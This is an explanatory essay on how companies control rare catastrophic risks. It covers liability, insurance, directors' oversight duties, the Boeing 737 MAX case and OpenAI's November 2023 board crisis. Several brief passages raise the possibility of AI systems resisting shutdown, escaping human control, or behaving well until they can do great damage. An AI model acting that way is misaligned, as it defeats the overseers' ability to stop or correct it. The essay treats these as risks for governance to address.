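# Corporate control of rare, catastrophic technological risks and the limits of shutdown

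## What company control is, and why a rare catastrophe strains it

Corporate control is the power to decide what a company does and what happens to the things it owns, such as machines, buildings, patents, software and data. It normally includes the power to stop. The owner of a chemical works can close it, an airline can ground its aircraft, and a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models can end the training or switch a model off. This power works well enough in everyday business, because an owner who lets a machine wreck itself has to buy a new one. It comes under strain when the possible harm is very unlikely, very large, and would fall mostly on other people. Companies in aviation, oil, chemicals and nuclear power have faced such risks for decades. With advanced AI, the machine itself may also work against the order to stop, a difficulty those industries have hardly faced.

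### Who decides in a company

Shareholders, directors and managers share the decisions in a company. Shareholders supply capital. Directors sit together as a board and answer for how the company is run. Managers, the senior ones of whom American law calls officers, run it day to day. Most of the largest American companies incorporate in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the founding document (the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Every other American state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, an online library of law-school texts.

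So a shareholder who thinks a plant is unsafe cannot order anyone to close it, but shareholders can choose the people who give the orders. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the shares can generally remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. One exception is when directors serve staggered terms, in which case shareholders can normally remove them only for cause. Shareholders also vote on fundamental changes, such as amending the founding document or selling the whole company. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, revised 2023) gives practical reasons for keeping them out of other decisions. Shareholders differ in their interests, skills and time horizons, and business decisions have to be made faster than shareholder votes would allow.

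The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to the law. The board has wide discretion because, under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly as long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted in good faith and with due care. The rule can protect a board that closes a profitable plant on a well-founded suspicion, as well as one that considers the same suspicion carefully and keeps the plant open. But directors may not have the company break the law to make a profit.

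Under the Delaware statute, a board acts by majority vote at a meeting with enough directors present, or without a meeting if every director consents in writing or electronically. Both procedures are too slow for the first ten minutes of an emergency, so the order to stop a running machine will usually come from a manager. The manager has whatever authority the bylaws and the board have granted, and knows far more about the machine than the directors do.

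### The right to decide what no contract foresaw

Economists usually use the theory of incomplete contracts to explain why the right to stop a machine should belong to its owner rather than to the customers who depend on it or the workers who run it. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart began the theory in the summer of 1983 by asking why one firm would ever buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it.

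Their answer starts from the gaps in contracts. Economists had mostly studied complete contracts, which specify in advance what each party will do in every possible situation. Real contracts, Hart (2017) wrote in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, "are poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". Nobody can list every future event, and describing even the foreseeable ones in terms that a court could enforce costs too much.

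When an event occurs that a contract doesn't cover, someone still has to decide what to do. The central idea, according to the Nobel Prize's summary for general readers, *Contract theory* (2016), is that a contract that cannot specify what to do must specify who decides. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract names, and residual rights, which are all the rest. It defines owning an asset as holding the residual rights. In its simplest example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants another print run. The contract has no clause about this, so whoever owns the press decides.

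Who holds this right affects how people behave long before anyone uses it. In Hart's example, a power company builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract does not mention it. The mine's owner may then supply dirty coal or charge a high price for clean coal, because the plant has no other mine nearby. A power company that foresees this may refuse to build next to the mine. If it buys the mine first, it can order clean coal and dismiss a mine manager who refuses. But the manager, now an employee who needs permission for every improvement, has less reason to think of any.

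Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduced ownership of an asset to a single power, the power to exclude other people from it. They illustrated the consequences with an example. A chef can learn a style of cooking at a personal cost of 100. The skill is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, but only aboard one particular yacht. Nobody can write a long-term contract, so the people whose consent is necessary will bargain after he has learned it and split the gain equally.

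- If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. His share is 240/3 = 80, less than the 100 he would spend, so he never learns the skill.
- If the tycoon owns it, the chef can ignore the skipper, whom the tycoon can easily replace. His share is 240/2 = 120, and he learns it.

The only difference between the two cases is who can keep whom off the boat. An owner who can exclude people from a physical thing indirectly has power over those who need it for their work. In practice, the owner can also stop the work, since locking the gate of a plant doesn't require knowing how to run it.

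The owner of a chemical plant has contracts with suppliers, customers, a lender and a trade union. Suppose the instruments show gas escaping one night by a route that none of the engineers had considered, and none of the contracts covers such a leak. The owner has the right to decide whether the plant runs, so she can shut it without asking any of the other parties, though she may owe a customer damages for a late delivery. In a company, this right is exercised by the board or a manager the board has authorized. The right has limits, as Grossman and Hart stressed. An owner may have signed part of it away, for instance to a lender who holds a machine as security, and a government can take more of it.

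Hart and Moore also distinguished the right to decide about an asset from the right to its profits. The same party usually holds both, but lawyers can split them, and some AI companies have tried to.

### Harm to outsiders, and harm that almost never comes

Grossman, Hart and Moore chose assumptions suited to explaining mergers. In their models, once an unforeseen event has happened, everyone can see what the contract left out, and the parties renegotiate at no cost. Anyone who stands to lose from the owner's choice can pay her to choose differently, and Hart also assumes that everyone has enough money to do so. Under these assumptions, the decision made after the event is efficient whoever owns the asset, and the only inefficiency is in the investments made earlier.

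The people downwind of the chemical plant do not fit this picture because they have no contract with the owner to renegotiate. They may not know about the leak, and they could hardly raise enough money in time to pay her to stop production for the night. Harm to people outside a company who have no part in its decisions is called external harm. It is a familiar by-product of new technology. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded gasoline, oil spills and the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS among the harmful products that companies have sold for profit.

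Most of the items on Strine's list harmed large numbers of people steadily, over years. A tail risk, by contrast, is a very large harm with a very low probability, named for the thin far end, or tail, of a statistical distribution. The hard case for company control is a harm that is both external and a tail risk. The exhaust from leaded gasoline was only external, and a freak fire that would ruin nobody but the owner is only a tail risk.

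Rarity is a problem in itself because an owner who learns quickly from harms that happen every month may learn nothing about a tail risk until it is too late. Suppose that each of 1,000 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of an explosion that would destroy the nearby town. After thirty years, about 997 of them will have had no explosion. If the managers cut corners and the yearly chance triples, about 991 will still have had none. Almost every plant in either group has a spotless record, so nobody can tell from one plant's record which group it belongs to.

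Advanced AI has no long record from which to estimate how often catastrophes happen. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the ways AI could cause a catastrophe into four sources: malicious use, competition that pushes companies and countries into unsafe choices, accidents inside the organisations that build it, and systems that escape human control. For the accidents, it draws on Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Some of the outcomes it describes are existential, meaning that humanity could not recover from them, which rules out the usual remedy of learning from the first disaster. The paper surveys possibilities and illustrates them with fictional scenarios, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely any of it is.

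### What it takes to stop

"Stopping" can mean three acts, which arguments about AI often conflate. A company can pause development of an unfinished system, withhold the release of a finished one, or halt a system that is already running. Below, "shutdown" refers only to the third. The maker of a new pesticide could likewise abandon the research, keep the product off the market, or shut down the reactor that makes it.

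Withholding a model, pausing development and shutting down a system protect against different things. A company that withholds an AI model from customers may still use it internally to write software for its own staff, so withholding does little to prevent an accident inside the company. A pause in development leaves every earlier model in use. A shutdown deals with the system that is causing trouble now, but it has to work while the system is running and customers and other machines depend on it, perhaps within minutes.

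For a private company to stop in time, with no government forcing it, five conditions have to hold. On the night of the leak they look like this:

1. A reason to stop. Closing the plant costs the owner money at once, and the gas may harm only the town. She has to care about that harm, or expect to pay for it.
2. The power to order it. The person who wants to stop must be someone whose order counts, and whom nobody can overrule or dismiss before it takes effect.
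3. Evidence in time. An instrument has to pick up the gas, and someone has to believe the reading while stopping can still help.
4. A means of halting. There must be a valve, and closing it must not set off something worse.
5. A system that complies. Once the valve closes, the reaction has to die down.

Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. A conscientious board with full authority cannot control a risk if its evidence about that risk is unreliable. Pausing development or withholding a release depends mostly on the reason, the power and the evidence, because the company only has to refrain from doing something, whereas a shutdown needs all five conditions. The following sections cover the conditions in order, then what competitors and governments can add.

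In a chemical plant, the fifth condition depends on physics and good design, because a runaway reaction has no aims and will not look for a way around the valve. The property-rights theory makes a similar assumption about what an owner controls. Hart stressed that it concerns control over non-human assets, and that buying the coal mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, because he could go on bargaining as an employee. In these models, only people can refuse. Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate governance, saw that AI might not fit. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023, just after the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had dismissed a chief executive who was back within days. It asks, "[W]hat happens if the AI becomes uncontrollable?" (quoted in Matteo Gatti's review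 for the legal journal Jotwell). In Grossman and Hart's terms, the question is what a right of control is worth if the asset becomes uncontrollable.

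## What a company and its directors stand to lose from a catastrophe

The owner of the leaking chemical plant needs a reason to close it for the town's sake. The law usually gives her one by making her pay for the harm afterwards. If she expects to pay for all of it, she will guard the town as carefully as she guards her own machines. But she cannot pay more than she has. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay what a court orders them to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He will treat the accident as if it did $30,000 of harm, because that is the most he can lose.

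### A company that could never pay

Suppose a company spends x a year on safety. The chance of an accident that year is p(x), which falls as the company spends more. The accident would do harm H, and the company has assets A. The best level of spending for society as a whole is the one that minimises

x + p(x) · H.

A company that has to pay for any harm it causes, and that cares only about its average gains and losses, will minimise

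x + p(x) · min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. The two sums are identical as long as the company could pay for the accident. Once H exceeds A, the company ignores the excess.

Suppose a company has $100 billion of assets and a machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of harm. A safety measure that costs $1 billion a year would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000.

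| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| Average yearly loss without the measure | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Average yearly loss with the measure | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Yearly saving from the measure | $9 billion | $90 million |
| Yearly cost of the measure | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Society would gain $8 billion a year after paying for the measure, but the company would be $910 million a year worse off, so it declines. The company would need assets of about $1.1 trillion for the measure to pay for itself. A few technology companies are worth more than that, and on these numbers they would buy it. Society should still want the measure if it cost $8 billion a year, but a company would then need assets of nearly $9 trillion to justify buying it.

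The gap is even wider when the company decides whether to run the machine at all. Without the measure, the machine does $10 billion of harm in an average year, but the company counts only $100 million of it, so it will run the machine for a profit of $200 million a year. Even with the measure, the machine costs society $2 billion a year, $1 billion for the measure and $1 billion in remaining harm, so society should want it stopped unless it is worth more than that. Shavell made the same point about an electric utility with $100 million of assets. The utility might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility could never lose more than its $100 million.

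Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that judgment-proof companies take more care under negligence, because enough care frees them from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. In the example, the difference is too small to make the measure worth buying. If a court would have required the measure, buying it saves the company $100 million a year under negligence, compared with $90 million under strict liability, which is still only a tenth of the price.

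### Reputation and the founders' own fear

Companies also want to protect their reputations. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 had cost Boeing about $22.5 billion by 2020, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a summary for law students. Losses on that scale can give a company a strong reason to prevent accidents that it expects to survive. But reputation is one of the company's assets, so it is already included in A, the price the owners could sell the company for, and the company can lose it only once. Concern for reputation gives a company no reason to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no customers.

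The founders of an AI company would die along with everyone else if their system killed everyone, which gives them a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on customers or courts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that destroying the world is bad for the person who does it, but that this person doesn't feel the full harm of eight billion deaths. The example shows how weak the founders' reason can be. Suppose a founder values his own survival at $10 billion. The safety measure lowers his yearly chance of death by 9 in 10,000, which is worth $9 million a year to him, or less than 1% of what the measure costs.

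A founder may also greatly underestimate the danger, or believe that a competitor would build the same system anyway. Some founders do care about strangers' lives for their own sake, so the missing incentive matters less for them. Whether they can act on that concern depends on who else has power in the company.

### Shareholders who own the whole market

Large investment funds often hold shares in almost every listed company. According to standard theory, such shareholders want managers to take more risks than a single owner would, because one company's ruin hardly affects the rest of their holdings. In *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, a 2014 article about banks, Armour and Gordon argued that these shareholders want managers to take fewer risks when one company's ruin spreads to others. A big bank's failure can bring down other banks and cut off credit to companies that borrow, and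 the funds own shares in those companies too.

Suppose that $4 trillion of the $10 trillion harm would fall on other listed companies, and that a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including the dangerous one. The fund's share of the measure's cost is $50 million a year. The measure would save the other companies an average of $3.6 billion a year, of which the fund's share is $180 million. The fund should want the company to pay for the measure even though the company's share price would fall.

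*Rewiring Corporate Law* proposes changing corporate law to use the preferences of shareholders who own the whole market at the companies most able to cause a catastrophe, for instance by changing the rules that give some shares more votes than others. Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, also expects these shareholders to resist companies that push costs onto other companies, though he notes that hedge funds and other investors with concentrated holdings have different preferences. A company that has never sold shares to the public may have few market-wide shareholders.

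Armour and Gordon cite studies of the 2008 financial crisis in which the banks whose executives had the strongest incentives to raise the share price took the greatest risks and suffered the greatest losses. The investment funds that owned those banks did not restrain them. Strine gives a likely reason: fund managers are themselves under pressure to show short-term profits, and they pass that pressure on to the companies developing AI.

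Even a fund that acted on its financial interest would count only part of the harm. Deaths cost it money only to the extent that they reduce company earnings, and it can never lose more than its whole portfolio. But its motive to prevent a catastrophe applies beforehand, so it doesn't depend on a court surviving the event.

### Making sure that someone can pay

If the trouble is that a company has too few assets at stake, the law could try to increase them. A company can deliberately limit what it stands to lose by putting a dangerous business into a subsidiary with little money. Strine therefore proposes that liability for harm from AI pass up the chain of ownership until it reaches an entity with enough capital and with human managers. If that entity could not pay either, its individual investors would have to. A government could also require a minimum level of assets before a company can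 start. Shavell objected that this shuts out some companies that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant might have a small chance of causing several million dollars of damage, which averages out to only $100,000 a year. Its owner may be willing and able to pay the $100,000 without having the millions.

Insurance can turn a rare, enormous loss into a yearly bill that a company can pay, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insures himself against a liability of $100,000, 70% of his premium covers losses he would never have paid. So the law would have to make insurance compulsory. If premiums equaled the average loss, the company in the example would pay $10 billion a year without the safety measure and $1 billion with it. It would then spend $1 billion on the measure to save $9 billion in premiums. If it could not earn enough to cover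 the measure and the remaining premium, it would stop the activity.

This requires an insurer that can pay $10 trillion. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently tend to cover at most around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. An insurer cannot pay damages larger than its own capital, so it has the same reason as the company to ignore the excess when it sets prices.

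Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how much care a company takes, and to weaken it when they cannot. In an example from his earlier paper, a utility with $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of insurance may train its operators badly if the insurer cannot see the training, because the insurer will pay for the accident. Without the policy, the utility would risk losing its own $200 million. An insurer would find it harder to check the safety of an AI system than to check a fire door, because, in Weil's view, even the leading developers don't know how to build safe systems.

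Some insurers are leaving the market for AI coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company whose policy contains such an exclusion has to pay for any excluded harm from its own assets, which would run out in a catastrophe.

American nuclear power shows how far pooling can extend an industry's insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each operator buys about $500 million of insurance for a reactor site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This shared obligation gives operators a reason to care about safety at one another's plants, and the money comes mostly from companies that the accident has not ruined. But the operators owe nothing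 beyond the pool, and Congress then decides what to do about the remaining victims. A pool of that size would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion harm. A similar pool for AI would have only a few large developers to contribute, so each would have to promise far more than a nuclear operator does, and a worldwide catastrophe could ruin all of them together.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims. He proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk beforehand, when an AI system does some smaller harm in a way that could easily have gone much worse. The developer would compensate the people it had hurt and also pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the plaintiff's loss.

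In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined a smaller accident that could have gone much worse. The odds that it would kill a million people were 1 in 10,000, and the odds that it would kill everyone were 1 in 1,000,000. On average, the first risk amounts to 100 deaths and the second to 8,000, which at $10 million a life comes to $81 billion. Weil would spread this sum over the cases in which a court can still collect, so that a developer expects to pay for the whole risk it takes.

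This works better the more often near misses happen. The machine in the earlier example does an average of $10 billion of harm a year, nearly all of which a court could not collect after a catastrophe. If the machine also has a near miss every five years, a court could recover the full amount by charging about $50 billion each time. If it has one only every twenty years, the court would have to charge $200 billion. That is twice what the company has, so the company would be judgment-proof even for a near miss.

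And some catastrophes may give no warning. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that his scheme does nothing about a risk that produces no smaller accidents first, such as an AI system that behaves well until it can do great damage. The online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* raised the related problem that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that cost them money while leaving the large risk unchanged. The reply was that courts should award the highest damages where preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. That principle is right, but a court would need to know a good deal about how AI systems fail to apply it.

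Current American law is also an obstacle, because a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must normally show malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be in proportion to the compensation. Juries would also have to choose between experts who disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Weil does not think the juries' estimates need to be accurate, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction, because the developer responds to what it expects to pay on average.

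Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung replied to this line of argument that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments can regulate advanced AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagreed, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, that outsiders bear the risk, and spares the government from having to know which precautions work, since the companies have most of the expertise. His later framework, which Harvard College (2026) announced for a talk he was to give in February 2026, combines several remedies, including strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

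### When directors are liable for failing to watch

A director can have something to lose even when the company does not. Shavell's list of remedies includes criminal penalties because prison can deter someone whose assets are too small for the threat of damages to do so. Shareholders, though, usually seek money from directors. They can sue for breach of a duty of oversight, which the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for corporate disputes, set out in a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company.

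Under this duty, directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and they must not ignore its warnings. *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), from the law firm Goodwin, explains that a shareholder must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either knowing that they were not doing their jobs or ignoring red flags. Showing that the system worked badly is not enough. Delaware treats such bad faith as a breach of loyalty. A company's founding document may excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

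For two decades, shareholders rarely got far with such claims, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had recalled all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, killed three people. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's managers had received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, and the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings mentioned none of them. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

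The lower court had thrown the claim out because Blue Bell had safety procedures in its factories, and the shareholder seemed to be complaining only that they had failed. The Supreme Court asked what the board itself had done to keep informed about food safety, on which an ice-cream company's survival depends. On the facts alleged, the board had made no effort. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a law firm's note on the ruling, explains that directors have wide discretion over how to design a reporting system but must try to have one.

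### The Boeing case

Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, a company many times larger. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, also killing everyone on board. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) decided whether Boeing's shareholders could sue its directors. The facts in her opinion come from the shareholders' complaint and its attached documents, and were never tested at trial.

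The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, which tended to tip its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. After a change in 2016, a reading from a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft could trigger MCAS, although bad weather or a bird could easily make that sensor fail. Boeing's own analysis showed that a false reading could be catastrophic if the pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing concluded that a dangerous failure was almost inconceivable because it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, an assumption that proved badly wrong.

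None of the five committees of Boeing's board was responsible for the safety of the aircraft, and the board did not regularly discuss it. The audit committee dealt with risk in general. It reviewed a list of the company's main risks once a year and sometimes heard presentations on safety in the factories. The company's internal Safety Review Board handled complaints about aircraft safety but had no way of passing them to the directors. When the directors approved the MAX in August 2011, nobody asked whether larger engines would make the plane less safe, according to three people who were there.

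In the summer of 2018, before either crash, a manager at the factory near Seattle asked the head of the 737 programme to stop production. He said that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, and that he had seen the military shut down larger operations over less serious problems. The programme head replied, "The military isn't a profit making organization." The manager retired soon afterwards, and his warning never reached the board.

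After the first crash, the American aviation regulator estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two or three years unless Boeing changed the MCAS software. Boeing's chief executive first wrote to the directors about the crash a week after it happened. He told them that he believed the fleet was safe, and he did not mention MCAS. Later that month he denied a newspaper report that Boeing had withheld information about the software, calling it categorically false. The fleet kept flying until the second crash.

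Shareholders normally cannot bring such a case themselves. The claim belonged to Boeing because the directors' failure had harmed the company, and a company's board usually decides whether it sues. To sue without the board's consent, the shareholders had to set out detailed facts showing that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of being liable themselves. Zurn called this "extremely difficult", but found that they had done it in two ways. The board had no system for learning about the safety of its aircraft, and it had treated the first crash as bad publicity when it should have seen a red flag. She dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue it.

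Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. The families of the dead received nothing from the settlement and had to bring their own claims. The amount was about 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing, and Boeing's losses exclude much of the harm to everyone else. A suit of this kind can recover only the company's losses, so those losses limit a director's liability just as they limit the company's own incentive to prevent harm. Such suits also come only after the harm is done. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the case in a series that followed some "corporate trauma", and no suit would follow a trauma that left no company or court behind.

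### Why a bad bet is not a breach

Suppose the directors of the company with the $10 trillion machine do everything that Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors failed to do. They set up a safety committee, which learns that the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. They discuss the $1 billion measure for an afternoon, work out that it would save the company only $90 million a year, and vote against it. If no law requires the measure, the business judgment rule will probably protect them, and the minutes of the meeting will be their best defence. (A public benefit corporation's directors must also weigh the interests of the people it affects.)

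In 2009 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against the directors of Citigroup, a bank that had lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages. The shareholders had argued that the directors ignored clear signs of danger in the housing market. The court held that directors' duty to watch for wrongdoing does not make them liable for misjudging a business risk. The usual argument for this leniency is that shareholders who spread their money across many companies want managers to take risks, and that few people would agree to be directors if each loss could cost them their savings.

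Armour and Gordon think this reasoning fails for banks whose collapse would spread to others, because the same shareholders should want those banks to take less risk. They propose making the directors and officers of such banks liable for careless risk-taking once the bank has suffered large losses, even if it has not gone bankrupt. This liability would cover bad bets, which the duty of oversight does not, though Armour and Gordon say they are much surer of the problem than of their solution. Extending the proposal to AI would also require an early loss that was large enough to sue over but small enough to survive.

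### Watching over AI

The duty of oversight could still make directors better informed about AI. Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion, applied its lesson in his 2025 article. Companies, including Boeing, tend to assign every kind of risk to the audit committee, whose members they choose for their knowledge of accounting. He wants each board to have a separate committee for the dangers specific to its industry, with members who understand them. He also wants directors to see the company's AI systems at work and keep asking questions until someone explains them in plain language. He gives the example of the energy company Enron, which tried to protect itself against a fall in its own share price by using entities that held almost nothing except Enron shares. Any director who had insisted on an explanation would have seen that this could not work.

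Many boards fall well short of this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a 2026 post by four advisers and business-school academics, cites surveys in which two-thirds of directors said their boards did not know enough about AI, and only 26% said they discussed it at every meeting. The post warns that a board that leaves AI entirely to its technology chief may breach the duty to set up a reporting system, while one that rushes ahead for fear of missing out may breach the duty to monitor. However, the post is mainly about companies that use AI, and its authors sell advice to boards.

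They also disagree with Strine about the remedy. They would divide the work among the board's existing committees, giving controls to the risk committee and disclosure to the audit committee, whereas he thinks an overloaded audit committee will miss important risks. Boeing's experience supports Strine, because its committee responsible for risk in general spent its time on financial risk. A Delaware court would probably accept either arrangement. Under both, directors who have heard that a system is dangerous can still decide in good faith to keep it running.

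## Who has the power to make a company stop

Directors who decide that a system is too dangerous to run still have to get the company to obey them. The managers work for the board, but the company also depends on staff who can resign, investors who can refuse to put in more money, and suppliers who rent it computers, none of whom the board can command. OpenAI's directors learned how much influence these groups had in November 2023, when they dismissed their chief executive and took him back within five days.

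### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors and left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had helped design a structure in which the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. The directors chose their own successors, and no investor could remove them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, withhold a model or close the business without asking investors.

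On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, but gave the public no example. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned that evening.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return. The employees had financial reasons as well as loyalty to want him back, because they owned equity in a business valued at over $80 billion and the dismissal seemed likely to wipe out much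 of that value.

Late on 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. No court had ruled against the board and no shareholder had voted. The directors still had every legal right they had held on Friday, but using them would have left the board in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

People still disagree about whether the board was trying to make OpenAI safer. A law firm that the new board hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the company's safety mission demanded it. Helen Toner, a director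 who lost her seat, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures.

If Toner is right, both explanations are partly true. Directors learn about a model mostly from the people who build it, so if they cannot believe the chief executive, they cannot tell whether the model is safe. Distrust can therefore be a safety concern even if no particular model worries them. But Toner was defending her own decision, and the investigators worked for a board formed in the deal that brought Altman back. In any case, the directors never ordered OpenAI to pause development or withhold a model, so the episode is weaker evidence about who can order a stop than about who can dismiss a chief executive.

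### People, money and computing

Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory suggests that the board should have won, because it controlled OpenAI's models, brand and contracts. The theory has an exception for an indispensable employee, like the manager of Hart's coal mine.

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, explains how someone can have power in a company without owning anything. A company gives some people access to a critical resource, meaning the ability to work with it. The resource might be a machine, an idea or another person. Someone who uses this access to develop skills that fit the resource becomes valuable to the company, and gains power because they can threaten to withdraw those skills.

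The threat to leave is usually limited because employees' skills are worth most alongside the resource they work with. The chef in Hart and Moore's example needs access to one particular yacht. Similarly, a researcher who has spent years on one company's models loses some of the value of that experience by moving to a company that doesn't have them. OpenAI's staff would have lost much less by accepting Microsoft's job offer, since Microsoft ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and held a licence to its technology.

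Directors who did not care about profit could have let the investors lose everything. But even they had reason to take the employees' threat to leave seriously, because the employees would have gone on building similar systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

A threat to leave works best when many people make it at once and have somewhere to go. When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, quit in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI carried on, and Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor whose seven founders had left OpenAI. People who resign because they want a company to slow down also give up whatever influence they had inside it. Fried and Reiter count the eventual departure of OpenAI's apparently most safety-minded researchers among the harms of the 2023 dismissal.

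Investors who supply money in stages have a similar power. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar whose work Fried and Reiter cite, points out that venture capital firms can use the next round of funding to press a young AI company to give safety less priority. A founder who is hard to replace can also resist a board that wants to emphasise safety. A supplier of computing power can badly damage a company that has nowhere else to train its models.

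Some stops are harder to impose than others. Employees who believe the board is about to destroy their company have good reason to revolt. A three-month delay to one model would hurt them far less, and few would change jobs over it. So a board that could not remove a popular chief executive might still be able to withhold a release, particularly if it already had a procedure for that.

### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

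In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the equity. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document.

The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. They satisfy their duty to balance the interests if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Living downwind of a chemical plant would not give someone the right to sue its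 owner under this law. The company must also report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years.

The form therefore allows a board to stop even when stopping would lose money, but does not require it to. A director who wants to withhold a profitable model can cite the statute when shareholders complain. But no test result or accident obliges the board to consider whether to stop, and only investors, who would often lose money if the company stopped, can enforce the duty.

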